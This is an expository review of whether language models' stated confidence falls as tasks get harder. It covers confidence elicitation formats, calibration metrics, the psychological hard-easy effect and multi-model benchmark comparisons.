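# Whether language models' stated confidence falls as tasks get harder

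## The question and how it is measured

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give its own estimate of the probability that its answer is right. Researchers call this number verbalized confidence, or stated confidence. Asking for it takes one extra line in the prompt, and this works even with commercial models whose internal probabilities outsiders cannot see. It is much less clear whether the average stated confidence falls when the questions get harder and the model starts to get them wrong.

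Whether stated confidence falls as tasks get harder matters most to people who don't have an answer key. Suppose a company has three sets of questions, on tax law, its product manuals and chemistry, and wants to know which set a model will do worst on before paying experts to check the answers. If the model's average confidence falls along with its accuracy, the company can rank the sets by confidence, but if the average is near 90 percent on all three, that ranking will be close to random.

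Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) studied a version of this problem in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*. They built 316 prediction tasks from 31 tables of data in fields such as medicine and finance, and asked what a user could learn about a model's performance from the unlabeled data alone. One candidate signal is the model's average confidence over all rows of a task. Another is the model's answer when it is given a description of the task and asked how well it expects to do. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) distinguishes judging one fixed model across many unlabeled datasets from choosing among many models on a single dataset. The company with three question sets has the first problem, and a signal that identifies the best of ten models could still fail to identify the hardest of ten tasks.

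### Asking for the number

The simplest method asks for an answer and a number together. A prompt of this kind might read:

> Answer the question below. Then give the probability that your answer is correct, as a whole-number percentage from 0 to 100. Write only the answer and the number.

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) prompted models to give an answer and a percentage for their confidence in it. Their sample output for a small arithmetic problem is "3, 85%". Most of the confidence values they collected were between 80% and 100%.

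With multiple-choice questions, researchers can instead ask the model for a probability for every option. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, did this for several of their question sets, told the models to make the probabilities sum to 1, and rescaled them when they did not. *BAS* (2026) has a version for open questions, in which the model lists its top few guesses with confidences that must sum to 1. In the per-option format, if the model picks the option it rates most likely, that option's probability cannot be below 25 percent with four options or 50 percent with two. A model that gives only a single confidence number has no such minimum and can give a lower figure, such as 10 percent.

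In the third format, the model states its confidence in words. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, offered seven labels from "very low" to "very high" and spaced them evenly from 0 to 1. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) has ten, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and prints a probability range next to each. The way labels are converted to numbers affects average confidence, since "very high" counts as exactly 1.0 on the seven-label scale, while "Almost certain" covers anything from 0.9 up.

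*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested five small Qwen2.5 models to see whether these formats measure the same quantity, and found very little agreement. The rank correlation (1 for identical orderings, 0 for unrelated ones) between a 0–100 confidence number and a five-label rating of the same questions was 0.13. Between the number and a choice to answer or pass, with a penalty for wrong answers, it was −0.07. This is probably partly because 13,121 of the 15,000 numbers were 90 or higher, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. Even so, the models passed on about 27 percent of the questions where they had stated 90 or more.

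Larger models also cluster their confidence reports on a few values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found that the three most frequent values made up between 78 and 92 percent of all reports from each of six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also found that a 0–20 scale separated right from wrong answers better than the usual 0–100 scale. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that rewording the request for confidence changes the stated confidence more than rewording the request for the answer. It is safer to keep the format and wording fixed when comparing tasks, because a difference of a few points between a task with labels and a task with percentages could come from the format alone.

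Missing answers are a less obvious problem. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts a refusal or an unreadable reply to a four-option question as a random answer with 25 percent confidence. Michael and colleagues drop such replies and keep only the questions that every model answered successfully. This cut their logic puzzles from 230 to 86 but their science questions only from 1,000 to 995. If the missing answers are mainly to the questions models find hardest, dropping those questions makes the hard task look easier and probably raises its mean confidence.

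### Definitions

Take a task with $n$ questions. Let $c_i$ be the stated confidence on question $i$, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

$$\text{mean confidence: } \bar c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i \qquad \text{accuracy: } a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \qquad \text{overconfidence} = \bar c - a$$

A negative value of the last is underconfidence. (ffrench-Constant and colleagues call the same quantity the calibration gap.)

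Overconfidence can be zero for bad reasons. Suppose a model states 100 percent on half the questions and 60 percent on the other half, and gets 80 percent right in both halves. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 80 percent, although every single number is 20 points off. Expected calibration error (ECE) catches this. It sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, usually ten groups of equal width, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy inside each group, and averages the gaps without their signs:

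$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar c_b - a_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$, $\bar c_b$ and $a_b$ are the size, mean confidence and accuracy of group $b$. In the example ECE is 0.20.

A low ECE does not mean that stated confidence is informative. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel, 2019) gives the limiting case of a classifier that always states 50 percent on a balanced two-class problem. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence gives the user no information. The classifier lacks discrimination, which is usually measured by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Xiong and colleagues report a similar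 case in which GPT-4, reasoning step by step through grade-school math problems, stated 100 percent on every one and got 93.6 percent right. Its ECE was fairly low, at 0.064, but its AUROC was 0.5 because its confidence never varied.

### Recovering mean confidence from ECE

Many papers print accuracy and ECE for each dataset but leave out mean confidence, which is the one number needed here. It is often possible to get it back, or at least to put a ceiling on it. Since the overall averages are just weighted averages of the group averages,

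$$|\bar c - a| = \Bigl|\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar c_b - a_b)\Bigr| \;\le\; \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar c_b - a_b\bigr| = \text{ECE}$$

On the left, overconfident and underconfident groups cancel. On the right they add up, so the right side can only be larger or equal. Wenger and colleagues prove the general form of this in different notation: they weigh a model's average confidence on its wrong answers against its average doubt on its right ones, and the difference works out to mean confidence minus accuracy. It follows that

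$$a - \text{ECE} \;\le\; \bar c \;\le\; a + \text{ECE}$$

Mean confidence reaches the upper end exactly when no group is underconfident, because then no underconfidence offsets the overconfidence in other groups. The GPT-4 case is consistent with this, since 93.6 plus 6.4 is 100. Michael and colleagues report all three quantities, so their results show how well the shortcut works when some groups are underconfident (all values in percent).

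| Model and question set | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | Actual mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, true/false trivia (BoolQ) | 85 | 8 | 93 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, logic puzzles (LSAT-AR) | 45 | 33 | 78 | 71 |
| GPT-4o, science questions (SciQ) | 97 | 5 | 102 | 92 |

On the trivia, the sum matches the mean to within rounding. On the logic puzzles, it is seven points too high because some confidence groups were underconfident. On the science questions, the sum is 102, which is impossible. GPT-4o was underconfident there, so the true mean is at the bottom of the range, 97 minus 5. The sum is therefore a good estimate where a paper's calibration plot shows overconfidence in every group, but otherwise it is only an upper bound. The error tends to be largest on easy tasks, where underconfidence is common, so using the sum makes confidence appear to fall more with difficulty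 than it does.

### Level, slope and order

Papers on calibration mostly report the level of confidence, meaning how high it is compared with accuracy. Whether confidence falls with difficulty depends on its slope, which is the change in mean confidence for each point of change in accuracy from task to task. With more than two tasks, it is the slope of the best-fitting line. A slope of 1 means confidence fully tracks accuracy, and a slope of 0 means confidence stays flat. Ranking tasks doesn't require a particular level or slope, only that confidence puts the tasks in the right order. Three invented models, each facing the same three tasks with the same accuracies, show how much level, slope and order can vary independently.

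| Mean confidence (%) | Accuracy 95 | Accuracy 70 | Accuracy 30 | Confidence slope | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 70 | 30 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Model B | 92 | 90 | 86 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Model C | 90 | 91 | 90 | 0.00 | 0 |

B and C are similarly calibrated by any measure. On the hardest task, B is overconfident by 56 points and C by 60, so neither's stated confidence should be taken at face value. But unlike C, B puts the three tasks in the correct order of difficulty, so it does as well as A at ranking them.

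Model B's ranking of the tasks is less reliable than model A's, because B's average stated confidence differs by only two points between the first two tasks. If each task has 100 questions and stated confidence varies by about 10 points from question to question, the standard error of that difference is 1.4 points, so a fresh sample of questions could reverse the order. Model A's gap of 25 points is too large for that to be a concern. A model with a small slope can still rank tasks correctly, but the ranking is reliable only if the samples are large and nothing else, such as answer format, shifts the averages by a point or two.

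Level and slope are also independent. A model that stated 65 percent confidence on all three tasks would have an average overconfidence of zero, since 65 percent is the mean of the three accuracies, but its slope would also be zero. Each time accuracy falls by one point, overconfidence rises by one minus the slope, so with any slope below 1, overconfidence grows as tasks get harder. Psychologists call this pattern in human judgment the hard-easy effect.

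### Hard for whom

All of this takes a task's difficulty to be the model's own error rate on it. Studies often use something else. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, define the difficulty of a problem $p$ by how many models in a reference group $M$ fail on it:

$$\hat D_M(p) = \frac{\text{number of models in } M \text{ that answer } p \text{ wrongly}}{|M|}$$

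Some studies measure a task's difficulty by how often a group of models fails it. They leave the model under study out of the group so that its own failures don't affect the difficulty rating. Other studies use labels made for people, such as school grade or the MATH benchmark's levels 1 to 5. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) has a strong model, Claude Opus 4.7, rate how hard each problem is, once for a typical language model and once for a college-educated person.

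These measures of difficulty agree only in part. Bao and colleagues found that, for a group of eight models, the rank correlation between model-based and human-derived difficulty was 0.35 on one set of math problems and 0.54 on another. The two can differ much more for a single model. On the logic puzzles from the law school admission test that Michael and colleagues used, Claude Haiku 3 got 29 percent right and OpenAI's GPT-o3 got 97 percent. GPT-o3's mean confidence was nearly the same on the science questions (83 percent) as on the puzzles (82 percent), but so was its accuracy (98 and 97 percent). Its steady confidence is therefore not a failure to track difficulty, even if one set looks harder to a person. Flat confidence across school levels is evidence of poor tracking only if the model's accuracy fell across those levels.

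Confidence can vary between questions within one dataset or between whole datasets. AUROC, as papers usually report it, measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers within a dataset, and a high AUROC neither implies nor requires a good slope across tasks. Suppose model A states 95 percent confidence on every question in its first task, 70 percent in its second and 30 percent in its third. Its AUROC within each task is 0.5, because every question gets the same confidence. Pooling the three tasks, with equal numbers of questions, raises the AUROC to 0.82, entirely because of differences between tasks. Model C could state lower confidence on its wrong answers within every task and still average about 90 percent on each task.

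A dataset is not always the right unit of analysis. Ren and colleagues count each column that a model has to predict as a separate task. For GPT-4o-mini, only 19 percent of the variation in predictive quality was between datasets. The other 81 percent was between tasks built from the same table, and an average over the whole table would have hidden it.

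## Why confidence may move less than accuracy: statistical theory

Most of the theory comes from psychologists, who studied how people's confidence changes with difficulty decades before language models could state theirs. In the standard task, a person reads a question with two options (is absinthe a precious stone or a liqueur?), picks one and states the probability that the choice is right. The scale runs from 50 to 100 percent, since anyone who thinks their choice is less than 50 percent likely to be right should pick the other option. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published the standard account of the hard-easy effect in 1977. They found that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got less than about 75 percent right, and underconfident on easier sets. Later authors also call this the difficulty effect or the discriminability effect.

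### The effect in people

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes two-option experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff that included two tasks close to impossible. In one, people judged whether a European or an Asian child had drawn a sketch. In the other, they predicted from a stock's price chart whether it would be up or down three weeks later. They got 53 percent of the drawings and 47 percent of the stocks right, which is close to chance, and their stated confidence had no visible relation to whether they were right.

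Across 16 experiments and parts of experiments, accuracy ranged over 49 points, from 43 to 92 percent, while people's mean confidence ranged over only 21, from 65 to 86 percent. The correlation between the two was 0.91. If their standard deviations are in the same ratio as their ranges, mean confidence rose by about 0.4 points for each point of accuracy (0.91 × 21/49). Mean confidence was therefore a good guide to which tests were harder, though a poor guide to how many questions people had got right.

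Some of the 16 data points were subsets the researchers had picked out afterwards, such as the questions most people got wrong. To check that this had not created the effect, they built a hard test and an easy test of 50 questions each from items they had used before. They gave the hard test to 48 new people and the easy test to 45, and the results were essentially the same.

### Random error in the report

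*Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) argues that random error in people's judgments can produce two seemingly contradictory findings, one that people are underconfident and the other that they are overconfident. Suppose a person has an accurate sense of each probability but adds a random error when reporting it. Many of the answers reported at 95 percent got there through an upward error, so fewer than 95 percent of them are right, and the person looks overconfident. If a researcher instead selects the questions where the true chance of being right is 95 percent, the same person looks underconfident, because the reports can fall far below 95 percent but rise only to 100, which pulls their average below 95.

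Mean confidence over a task involves the second kind of calculation. Suppose confidence is reported on a scale from 50 to 100, and the error is equally likely to be 20 points up or 20 points down. Any report that would fall below 50 or above 100 is set to that limit.

- If every answer has a 95 percent chance of being right, the reports are 75 and 100, and mean confidence is 87.5.
- At 75 percent, the reports are 55 and 95, and the mean is 75, which is correct.
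- At 55 percent, the reports are 75 and 50, and the mean is 62.5.

The confidence slope is 0.625, although the person has no bias. As the middle case shows, errors that are as often up as down cancel out in an average, so they change mean confidence only where an end of the scale cuts them off.

This limits what random error can explain in language models, which usually answer on a scale from 0 to 100. If a model gets 60 percent of a task right, the same error leaves its mean confidence at 60, because the scale has room for errors in both directions, such as reports of 40 and 80. Random error would make a model underconfident on very easy tasks, but it can't produce a mean of 90 percent on a task with 60 percent accuracy, so something else must raise the reports.

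### Weighing a signal against a prior

In the model of Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, the pull comes from what a person expected beforehand. Someone who has just finished a quiz has a rough feeling for how it went. The feeling is a noisy signal, right on average but with some error each time. A sensible person therefore doesn't take it at face value, and settles on an estimate somewhere between the signal and their prior expectation. If $y$ is the signal and $m$ the prior expectation,

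$$\text{estimate} = w\,y + (1-w)\,m, \qquad w = \frac{v_X}{v_X + v_E}$$

where $v_X$ is how much the person expected their score to vary before seeing the quiz and $v_E$ is the variance of the signal's error. A precise signal gets a weight near 1 and a vague one gets a weight near 0. (The article prints a different weight, apparently by mistake, since that version would leave some weight on the prior even when the signal had no error.)

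To apply this to tasks, let $y$ be a model's signal that its answer to one question is right, and average over all the questions in a task. The errors in the signal cancel out, the average signal equals the accuracy $a$, and

$$\bar c = w\,a + (1-w)\,m, \qquad \bar c - a = (1-w)(m-a)$$

Mean confidence changes by $w$ points for each one-point change in accuracy, so the confidence slope is $w$. Overconfidence is positive on tasks where accuracy is below the prior and negative on tasks where it is above. The table shows the results for a prior of 80 percent and a weight of 0.3, and for a model that always states 90 percent.

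| Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence, signal and prior | Overconfidence | Mean confidence, always 90 | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 84.5 | −10.5 | 90 | −5 |
| 70 | 77 | +7 | 90 | +20 |
| 30 | 65 | +35 | 90 | +60 |

This argument assumes that the prior is the same for every task and that the signal is right on average. If a model instead had a higher $m$ for product manuals than for tax law, and that difference roughly matched the difference in its accuracy, its slope would be steeper than $w$. The second assumption fails for trick questions.

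To make their predictions, Moore and Healy assume only that the estimate falls somewhere between the prior and the evidence; they don't claim that people carry out this calculation. They tested the predictions on 82 people, who each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes designed to be easy, medium or hard. After each quiz, and before seeing the answers, people gave a probability for every possible score from 0 to 10, under a payment rule that rewarded honest estimates.

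| Quiz difficulty | Average score | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 |

The slope through these three points is about 0.87. A regression on the individual quizzes gives nearly the same weight, 0.86, to the person's actual score, and a weight of 0.08 to the score they had expected before the quiz. Practice over the 18 rounds made no difference, as the theory predicts if people already make reasonable use of a noisy signal.

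People's uncertainty about their estimates supports the mechanism more directly. Those who spread their probabilities over a wider range of scores underestimated more on easy quizzes (a correlation of 0.45) and overestimated more on hard ones (0.47). This is consistent with the formula, in which estimates fall closer to the prior when the signal is vaguer.

Under the simple version, people's estimates should have been right at a score of about 5.36, the average they had expected, but the fitted line crosses from overestimation to underestimation at about 7. Moore and Healy suggest that people have better information on easy quizzes, because they can tell more easily that they know the capital of the United States than whether their guess about the best-selling album is right. The weight $w$ would then be larger on easy tasks. The slope was 0.92 between the medium and easy quizzes and 0.85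 between the hard and medium ones. If language models behave in the same way, their confidence will separate two easy tasks better than two hard ones.

These slopes are much steeper than the roughly 0.4 in the earlier experiments, probably in part because people were estimating a total score. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, notes that people are fairly good at guessing their accuracy on a whole set of questions, and that averaging their confidence in each answer gives a worse estimate. Ren and colleagues compared two signals for language models that differ in the same way: average confidence over the rows and a single forecast for the task.

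### A fixed habit, and why every slope below 1 looks alike

A third possibility is that stated confidence hardly depends on the question. A model may have learned that "90%" or "95%" usually follows an answer. In that case $w$ is near 0 and the prior is a habitual number. Merkle describes a comparable case in people, a student who finishes a 45-minute confidence experiment in three minutes.

That student also shows a hard-easy effect, as does anyone whose confidence slope is below 1. Merkle proves this and concludes that the effect is useless for finding out how people arrive at their confidence, because careful and careless judges both show it.

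Whether a study finds underconfidence as well as overconfidence depends on which tasks it includes. A model that states 90 percent confidence on every task is underconfident only where its accuracy is above 90 percent. A researcher who tests it on tasks with accuracies of 30, 60 and 85 percent will find overconfidence on all of them. If the researcher adds a task with 97 percent accuracy, the results will show the full hard-easy effect, with underconfidence on the easiest task. Flat confidence is therefore a form of the hard-easy effect, and the most extreme form possible unless confidence falls as accuracy rises.

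Since level and slope are independent, making a model less confident overall does not change its slope. If an instruction to be more careful lowers the model's usual stated confidence from 90 to 70 percent, overconfidence on the task with 30 percent accuracy falls from 60 points to 40, but underconfidence on the task with 95 percent accuracy grows from 5 points to 25. In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) suspected something similar in people. Few methods for reducing overconfidence had worked, and those that did seemed to direct people toward different answers without giving them a better sense of how much they knew.

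### How much of the effect is an artefact

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argued that much of the human hard-easy effect comes from the way researchers measure it. Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, so any error that raises measured accuracy lowers measured overconfidence by the same amount. This creates a negative relation between the two. In their example, four groups of questions all have a true accuracy of 75 percent and a mean confidence of 75 percent. By chance, measured accuracy comes out at 80, 70, 80 and 70 percent. Overconfidence is then −5, +5, −5 and +5 percentage points, a perfect negative correlation with measured accuracy, even though the groups are equally hard.

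Merkle considers a judge whose confidence on each question exactly equals the probability of being correct, with those probabilities spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent. The judge takes a series of tests that all draw their questions from the same pool, so accuracy differs between tests only by chance. The confidence slope is then 0.11, almost as flat as that of a judge who gives the same confidence regardless of difficulty.

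How much this matters for language models depends on how far apart the tasks are. The slope a researcher measures is the true slope multiplied by

$$\frac{\text{variance of true accuracy}}{\text{variance of true accuracy} + \text{variance of sampling error}}$$

as long as chance errors in accuracy and in confidence are unrelated. With 100 questions per task and accuracy around 70 percent, the sampling error has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. If true accuracies differ between tasks by a standard deviation of 25 points, the factor is 0.97 and the artefact hardly matters. If they differ by only 4 points, it is 0.43. Comparisons between very different benchmarks are therefore fairly safe. A comparison of similar tasks, or of "hard" and "easy" questions that a researcher has sorted by the model's own errors, is not.

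The ends of the scale also contribute to the effect, for the reason Erev and colleagues gave. On a scale from 50 to 100, average confidence cannot fall below accuracy when accuracy is 50 percent, or rise above it when accuracy is 100 percent. Juslin and colleagues estimated that people's reports contain random error with a standard deviation of about 14 points. This error alone would produce 6 points of overconfidence at 50 percent accuracy and 6 points of underconfidence at 100 percent.

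They corrected for both problems in 17 sets of their own data. To keep accuracy from entering the comparison twice, they followed Klayman and colleagues (1999) and split the questions in half, measuring accuracy on one half and overconfidence on the other. They report slopes of overconfidence, which can be converted to slopes of confidence by adding 1.

| Data | Slope of overconfidence | Confidence slope |
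|---|---|---|
| 17 sets, uncorrected | −0.63 | 0.37 |
| Corrected for the ends of the scale | −0.41 | 0.59 |
| Corrected by splitting the questions | −0.42 | 0.58 |
| Both corrections | −0.20 | 0.80 |

With both corrections, the effect is no longer statistically significant. But the 95 percent interval for the confidence slope runs from 0.53 to 1.07, which is consistent with either a substantial effect or none. Juslin and colleagues themselves also warn that errors may build up when one correction is applied after another.

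Splitting the questions also has a drawback. Accuracy on half the questions is still a noisy measure of difficulty, and noise on the horizontal axis flattens any fitted line, so the method makes a real effect look smaller than it is. One way around this is to estimate the confidence slope from both halves:

$$\hat b = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a_1, \bar c_2)}{\mathrm{cov}(a_1, a_2)}$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are accuracy on each half and $\bar c_2$ is mean confidence on the second. Chance errors in the two halves are independent, so they drop out of both covariances on average.

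The other remedy is to measure difficulty independently of the answers under study. Lichtenstein and colleagues did this by giving their hard and easy tests to new people, and Moore and Healy did it by fixing the difficulty of their quizzes in advance. The effect appeared both times, so chance errors in accuracy can't be the whole explanation. The limits of the scale could still explain it, since an average score of 0.71 out of 10 leaves little room to guess too low. For a language model, researchers can measure difficulty by how often other models fail the same questions.

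### Questions that are hard because they mislead

Juslin and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing questions. In 35 data sets, researchers had drawn the questions at random from a defined population, such as all German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. In another 95, they had selected the questions in some other way. Mean confidence was 73 percent for both kinds, even though accuracy was 8 points lower on the selected questions (64 percent) than on the random ones (72 percent).

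Their explanation is that quiz writers like surprising facts. When people are asked which of two cities is larger, they rely on clues that are usually right, such as which name is more familiar, and their confidence reflects how often such clues work. Questions chosen because they are exceptions are harder but don't feel harder. Accuracy was lower in the selected sets, so the ordinary hard-easy effect could explain some of the difference in overconfidence. But when Juslin and colleagues compared hard sets of selected and random questions, matched at 65 percent accuracy, overconfidence was still 10 points for the selected questions and 5 for the random ones.

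Harvey (1997) concluded from the literature that some overconfidence remains even when questions are selected at random. He also objected that critics who blame random error use the word "overconfidence" for a different phenomenon. Juslin and colleagues replied, in effect, that they could not find any study that showed significant overconfidence with randomly chosen two-option questions and accuracy above 75 percent.

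A single slope may therefore not hold for language models across all kinds of difficulty. Confidence may fall on questions about obscure facts, where the model has little to go on, but stay high on questions where a familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer. Benchmarks made up only of questions that earlier models got wrong probably contain many of the second kind.

### Telling noise from habit in a model's answers

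A model whose stated confidence contains a weak, noisy signal of task difficulty can show a similar slope to a model that habitually repeats one number. Averaging over more questions will bring out the order of the tasks only if the signal exists. Merkle recommends looking at the distribution of responses instead of the hard-easy effect, and several such checks are possible with a model.

The simplest way to tell random error from habit is to ask the same question many times. Random error should make the reported number vary between runs, while a habit should give nearly the same number each time. Random error would also scatter the numbers across questions, so Dai and Wang's finding that three values make up most of a model's reports looks more like habit. A number that is stable across runs can still contain a signal if it drops reliably on questions the model gets wrong, so it is also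 necessary to check discrimination within each task.

Researchers can also change the quality of the signal. Lichtenstein and colleagues asked two groups whether a European or an American had written a sample of handwriting. The group that had first studied labeled examples got 71 percent right and was much better calibrated than the group with unlabeled examples, which got 51 percent right. Researchers could do the same for a model by supplying useful reference material on some tasks. In Moore and Healy's formula, a more precise signal raises $w$, so mean confidence should follow accuracy more closely across those tasks. If the model's stated confidence were a fixed habit, accuracy would rise and confidence would stay the same.

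A model that habitually states high confidence may still have information about its errors. The small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested sometimes declined to answer questions where they had stated 90 percent or more, so some of their doubt may affect whether they answer but not the confidence they state. Round numbers don't prove a habit either. When Michael and colleagues had models predict people's age at death, Claude Haiku 3 gave only round figures, and its overconfidence rose by 1.00 point for each point of difficulty, as it would if its confidence stayed flat. Claude Sonnet 4 gave round figures 98.8 percent of the time, but its overconfidence rose by only 0.33 points for each point of difficulty.

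## Comparisons across knowledge, mathematics and reasoning benchmarks

The most direct evidence comes from testing one model on several benchmarks and comparing its mean confidence with its accuracy on each. Xiong and colleagues did this in 2023 with five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on eight datasets that covered common sense, arithmetic, symbolic puzzles, law and business ethics. Whatever the dataset, the models gave nearly all their confidence values in multiples of 5, mostly between 80 and 100.

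The published results include accuracy and expected calibration error but not mean confidence, so they give only an upper bound on mean confidence. When GPT-3.5 answered the grade-school arithmetic problems of GSM8K without writing out its reasoning, it got 28 percent right, and its mean stated confidence was at most 94 percent. On business ethics it got 67 percent right, with a mean confidence of at most 90 percent. On the three other datasets with published accuracies, it got between 46 and 66 percent right, and the upper bounds range from 90 to 95 percent. If these bounds are close to the true means, GPT-3.5 was no less confident on the datasets where it was least accurate.

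Another of their results avoids the problem of comparing different questions. When they told GPT-3.5 to reason step by step, its accuracy on the same arithmetic problems rose from 28 to 80 percent, so the problems became much easier for the model. The upper bound on its mean confidence fell from 94 to 90. Most of its stated confidence values were 80 or higher both times, so the mean can have risen by at most about ten points, while accuracy rose by 52 points.

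GPT-3.5 did much better with another prompt, which asked for its best few guesses and a probability for each. Its mean confidence was at most 42 percent on the arithmetic problems, where it got 23 percent right, and at most 79 percent on business ethics, where it got 67 percent right. If all five bounds were the true means, the confidence slope would be about 0.8. Part of that slope probably arises because the top guess on a yes/no question must get at least 50 percent when the probabilities add up to 100, while the top guess on an open arithmetic problem can get less. Still, a mean of 42 percent or less is far below the usual range, so at least one 2023 model could state low confidence on a hard dataset when the prompt format encouraged it.

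### Eleven models on the same question sets

Michael and colleagues published mean confidence directly, for 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Overall the models stated 88 percent and got 79 percent right. In four of the six question sets the models had to answer questions that each had one correct answer, and the averages over all 11 models for these sets are:

| Question set | Questions | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) |
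|---|---|---|---|
| Science trivia (SciQ) | 995 | 96 | 91 |
| Reading passages (SAT) | 173 | 94 | 82 |
| True/false trivia (BoolQ) | 2,503 | 82 | 92 |
| Logic puzzles (LSAT) | 86 | 59 | 84 |

The rank correlation between the last two columns is exactly zero. The models were overconfident on the logic puzzles and the true/false trivia. Every model except Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest, was underconfident on the science and reading questions. This pattern is the hard-easy effect, but mean confidence would have been useless for ranking the four sets by difficulty.

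The average for the logic puzzles mixes two groups of models. Four of the 11 got 95 percent or more of the puzzles right, so the puzzles weren't hard for them. The other seven got between 29 and 45 percent right, so they are a better test of whether confidence falls on harder tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 stated their lowest mean confidence on the puzzles. So did Claude Haiku 3, but by only a tenth of a point. GPT-4o and the two Llama models were more confident on the puzzles than on the reading passages. GPT-4o, for example, stated 86 percent confidence on the puzzles and got 36 percent right, but stated 79 percent confidence on the passages and got 93 percent right.

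Across the four sets, the confidence slope was between 0.02 and 0.04 for GPT-4o and the Llama models, and between 0.15 and 0.31 for the other four models. There are only 86 puzzles, so each accuracy on them has a standard error of about five points, which is far too small to explain gaps of 40 to 60 points between the puzzles and the reading passages.

Of the remaining two sets, one contains questions about people's age at death, deliberately varied in difficulty. The other, HaluEval, can't show whether confidence follows difficulty, because the models rate answers supplied by the researchers instead of answering the questions themselves. The prompt presents each supplied answer as the model's own earlier answer. About half are deliberately false, so accuracy is fixed at 52 percent for every model. Mean confidence in these identical answers ranged from 54 percent for GPT-o3 to 96 percent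 for Claude Sonnet 4.

### Knowledge questions

Questions about local culture are hard even for strong recent models. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,064 short factual questions written from native sources in 11 languages, on subjects such as local customs, history and idioms. For most models, only 20 to 50 percent of the answers given with stated confidence above 90 were correct.

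Chen and colleagues reported expected calibration error (ECE) for five models. Adding ECE to accuracy gives an upper bound on a model's mean stated confidence, and this bound is plausible for four of the five. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 39 percent of answers right and stated at most 98 percent confidence on average. The corresponding figures were 38 and 95 percent for Doubao-2.0-Lite, 25 and 93 percent for Qwen3-Next, and 45 and 79 percent for GPT-5.2, which had the lowest bound. For the fifth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the sum is 107 percent, which can't be a mean confidence. Chen and colleagues used a separate prompt to collect confidence, so accuracy in that run probably differed from the accuracy they published, and the other four bounds could be off for the same reason.

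Models also differ widely in how often they decline to answer, so their average stated confidence may not reflect how hard the questions are. In the main test, which didn't ask for confidence, Claude Opus 4.7 gave no definite answer to 39 percent of the questions and a wrong answer to 22 percent. GPT-5.5 gave no definite answer to 2 percent and a wrong answer to 43 percent.

Small models are more overconfident. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with ten options each. The models got 16 to 29 percent right, and their mean confidence exceeded their accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points. Adding the two figures for each model puts mean confidence at roughly 83 to 98 percent. This is an estimate, because the two figures may come from slightly different sets of replies.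 Using expected calibration error instead of the signed difference between confidence and accuracy would give only an upper bound.

They also measured the probability that each model assigned internally to the answer letter it chose. On the same questions, these probabilities averaged 25 to 60 points lower than stated confidence. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average was about 22 percent, almost the same as its accuracy. Its internal probabilities therefore reflected how hard these questions were, even though its stated confidence didn't.

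Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models to state their confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1 and, in a second run, as a percentage. The models were overconfident in both runs, though the amount varied. For four of them, it changed by less than ten points. Llama-3.2-3B's overconfidence fell from 60 points to 32, but in the second run only one of its three prompt versions produced enough readable replies to count.

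*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) is the widest comparison by subject, covering 33 models and 1,500 questions from MMLU, an older four-option exam benchmark. Cacioli sorted the questions into six groups of subjects and used AUROC to measure how well confidence separated right from wrong answers in each group. The average AUROC was highest for applied and professional subjects, at 0.75, and lowest for formal reasoning and natural science, at about 0.66. The applied questions were also the hardest group, with 83 percent accuracy, so confidence isn't necessarily less informative in harder subjects. This ordering holds for the models as a group, but an individual model's profile of scores across the six groups is too noisy to use. Profiles from two random halves of the same model's questions had a typical correlation of only 0.16.

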